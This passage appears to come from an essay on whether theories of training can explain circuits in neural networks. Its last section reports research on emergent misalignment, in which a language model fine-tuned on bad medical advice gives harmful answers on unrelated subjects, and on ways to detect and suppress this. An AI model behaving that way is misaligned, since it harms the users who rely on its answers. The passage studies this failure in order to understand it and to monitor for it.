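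Simon and colleagues admit that learning mechanics will be "too low-level" to answer questions about meaning on its own. As an example, they ask readers to write down a mathematical function that tells cats from dogs in a photograph. Nobody can write one, which is why people train networks to do it. A theory of gradients and average losses has no term for "cat", so researchers need other methods to find which part of the network responds to cats.

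One of their success stories shows how far a theory of training can go without touching on circuits. The best learning rate usually changes with a network's width, the number of units in each layer, so engineers can't simply tune a small network and copy the setting to a large one. Theorists worked out how to scale the settings with width, using rules of the form

η = η₀ × (width)ᶜ

where η₀ doesn't depend on the width and the theory determines the exponent c. With the right scaling, the best η₀ stays nearly constant, so engineers can tune it cheaply on a small network. This is prediction and design of the kind Biderman and colleagues ask for. Yet an engineer could use the rule for years without learning that transformers contain induction heads.

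Interpretability research also informs theory. Simon and colleagues credit interpretability researchers with finding phenomena for theorists to explain, including induction heads and the waves in networks that do modular addition. They want the two fields to cooperate and don't suggest that either could replace the other.

### Having the recipe without the description

Suppose a developer has the code, the data in their original order, the starting weights and every other random choice of a training run. Rerunning the code will reproduce the network exactly, apart from small differences between machines. Does this information explain a circuit that nobody has described?

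If the screening-off argument were a good argument against history, a parallel one would count against circuit descriptions. The full recipe r fixes the weights, and the weights and the input fix the output, so

P(y | x, r, θ) = P(y | x, r)

Something can completely determine an outcome without giving people an explanation they can use. A network's training recipe determines its outputs, so once the recipe is known, the weights add nothing to the prediction. If that meant the weights explained nothing, circuit descriptions would have no place in explaining outputs, which hardly anyone believes.

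People also can't use a recipe to explain a circuit they don't know about. Before Li and colleagues worked out the first-symbol rule, a developer with all 270 recipes could have said how each set of weights came about. But the developer couldn't have said that weight decay prevents that rule in one-layer models, because they would have had no reason to ask about it.

Researchers who know the possible rules may still be unable to predict, from general features of the training setup, which one a model will learn. In the parentheses models, weight decay favoured counting at depths of one and three layers but nesting at two. Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simplest depends on the settings. Even someone who expected weight decay to favour the simpler rule would have had to run the training code and examine the results to learn which rule it favoured at each depth.

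Theory could in principle predict a circuit before anyone has found it, as Darwin predicted a long-tongued moth. The margin theorem for modular addition is the kind of theory that could do this, but Morwani and colleagues proved it after others had found single-frequency neurons in trained networks. The coopetition model of Singh and colleagues came closer because it led them to notice a dip in performance they had missed, but they had built the model from a description of which layers the two strategies share.

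### Emergent misalignment

Researchers studying emergent misalignment have asked both how the behaviour works and why training produced it. In emergent misalignment, a language model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, becomes broadly misaligned and gives harmful answers on subjects outside that data. This is puzzling because the model could have fitted the data by giving bad advice only about medicine.

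Soligo, Turner and colleagues found a direction in the activations that different misaligned models share. They extracted it from one model, and removing it suppressed much of the misaligned behaviour even in models fine-tuned on different data. The direction therefore mediates the behaviour. Fine-tuning shifts the activations along it, and the rest of the model turns that shift into harmful answers.

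The shared direction explains why a model trained on bad medical advice also gives a harmful answer to a question about money. Knowing the direction may also be enough to control the behavior. Google DeepMind's team lists stopping emergent misalignment without changing the training data among its proxy tasks, and removing a direction is one way to attempt it. But the shared direction doesn't explain why fine-tuning produced a general change when a narrow one would have fitted the data.

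In separate experiments, Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the general solution with a narrow one, which they obtained by also penalising changes in the model's behaviour on other subjects. They found the general solution more efficient, meaning it reached a lower loss for the same size of weight change. It was also more stable, meaning its loss rose less when they disturbed the weights.

A toy model with invented numbers shows how efficiency can matter. Let fine-tuning adjust two weights that start at 0. The weight g acts on a general direction that affects every answer, and n acts on one that affects only medical answers. The harmfulness of an answer is

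2g + n on medical questions

2g on all other questions

The factor of 2 means that the general direction has twice as much effect per unit of weight. All the training data are medical and call for a harmfulness of 2, so the loss is ½(2 − 2g − n)². Using either weight alone brings it to zero:

| | General weight only | Narrow weight only |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (g, n) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Sum of squared weights | 1 | 4 |
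| Average loss after a random disturbance | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| Harmfulness on medical questions | 2 | 2 |
| Harmfulness on other questions | 2 | 0 |

The disturbance adds independent random noise to each weight, with a standard deviation of one-tenth of the solution's size, which is 1 for the general solution and 2 for the narrow one. The general solution is better on both measures, though both solutions fit the training data equally well.

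Gradient flow increases both weights here. The gradient for g is always twice the gradient for n, so g grows twice as fast, and training ends at g = 0.8 and n = 0.4. Answers to non-medical questions then have a harmfulness of 1.6, which means that four-fifths of the harmful behaviour has spread beyond medicine, although the data did not require this.

Someone examining this finished model could discover that removing the general direction lowers the harmfulness of medical answers from 2 to 0.4 and of other answers from 1.6 to 0. This corresponds to the finding about the shared direction. Explaining why g is 0.8 and not 0 also requires the learning rule, which puts more weight on whichever direction has the larger effect. This corresponds to the experiments on efficiency.

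Stability can explain why training favours the general solution only if something disturbs the weights, as the randomness of small batches might. Without such a disturbance, gradient flow would stay at a fragile solution with zero loss if it reached one.

Like other equilibrium explanations, the comparison of efficiency and stability leaves out the course of training, so it doesn't show when a model becomes misaligned or which examples contribute most. To find that out, researchers have to monitor the fine-tuning itself. Barez and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues (2026) identified internal features associated with emergent misalignment that could sometimes reveal it before behavioural tests did. Such monitoring requires a description of the features, even though its purpose is to intervene in training.

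Efficiency also doesn't explain why a general direction was so readily available. The factor of 2 in the toy model was a choice, but in a language model the corresponding quantity must come largely from pretraining, before the developer adds any bad medical advice. Barez and colleagues cite related evidence from Zhang and colleagues (2026) that activations measured before fine-tuning can predict how aligned a model will be afterwards. Applying the same harmful fine-tuning to successive pretraining checkpoints could test whether broad misalignment becomes possible only once the general direction has formed.
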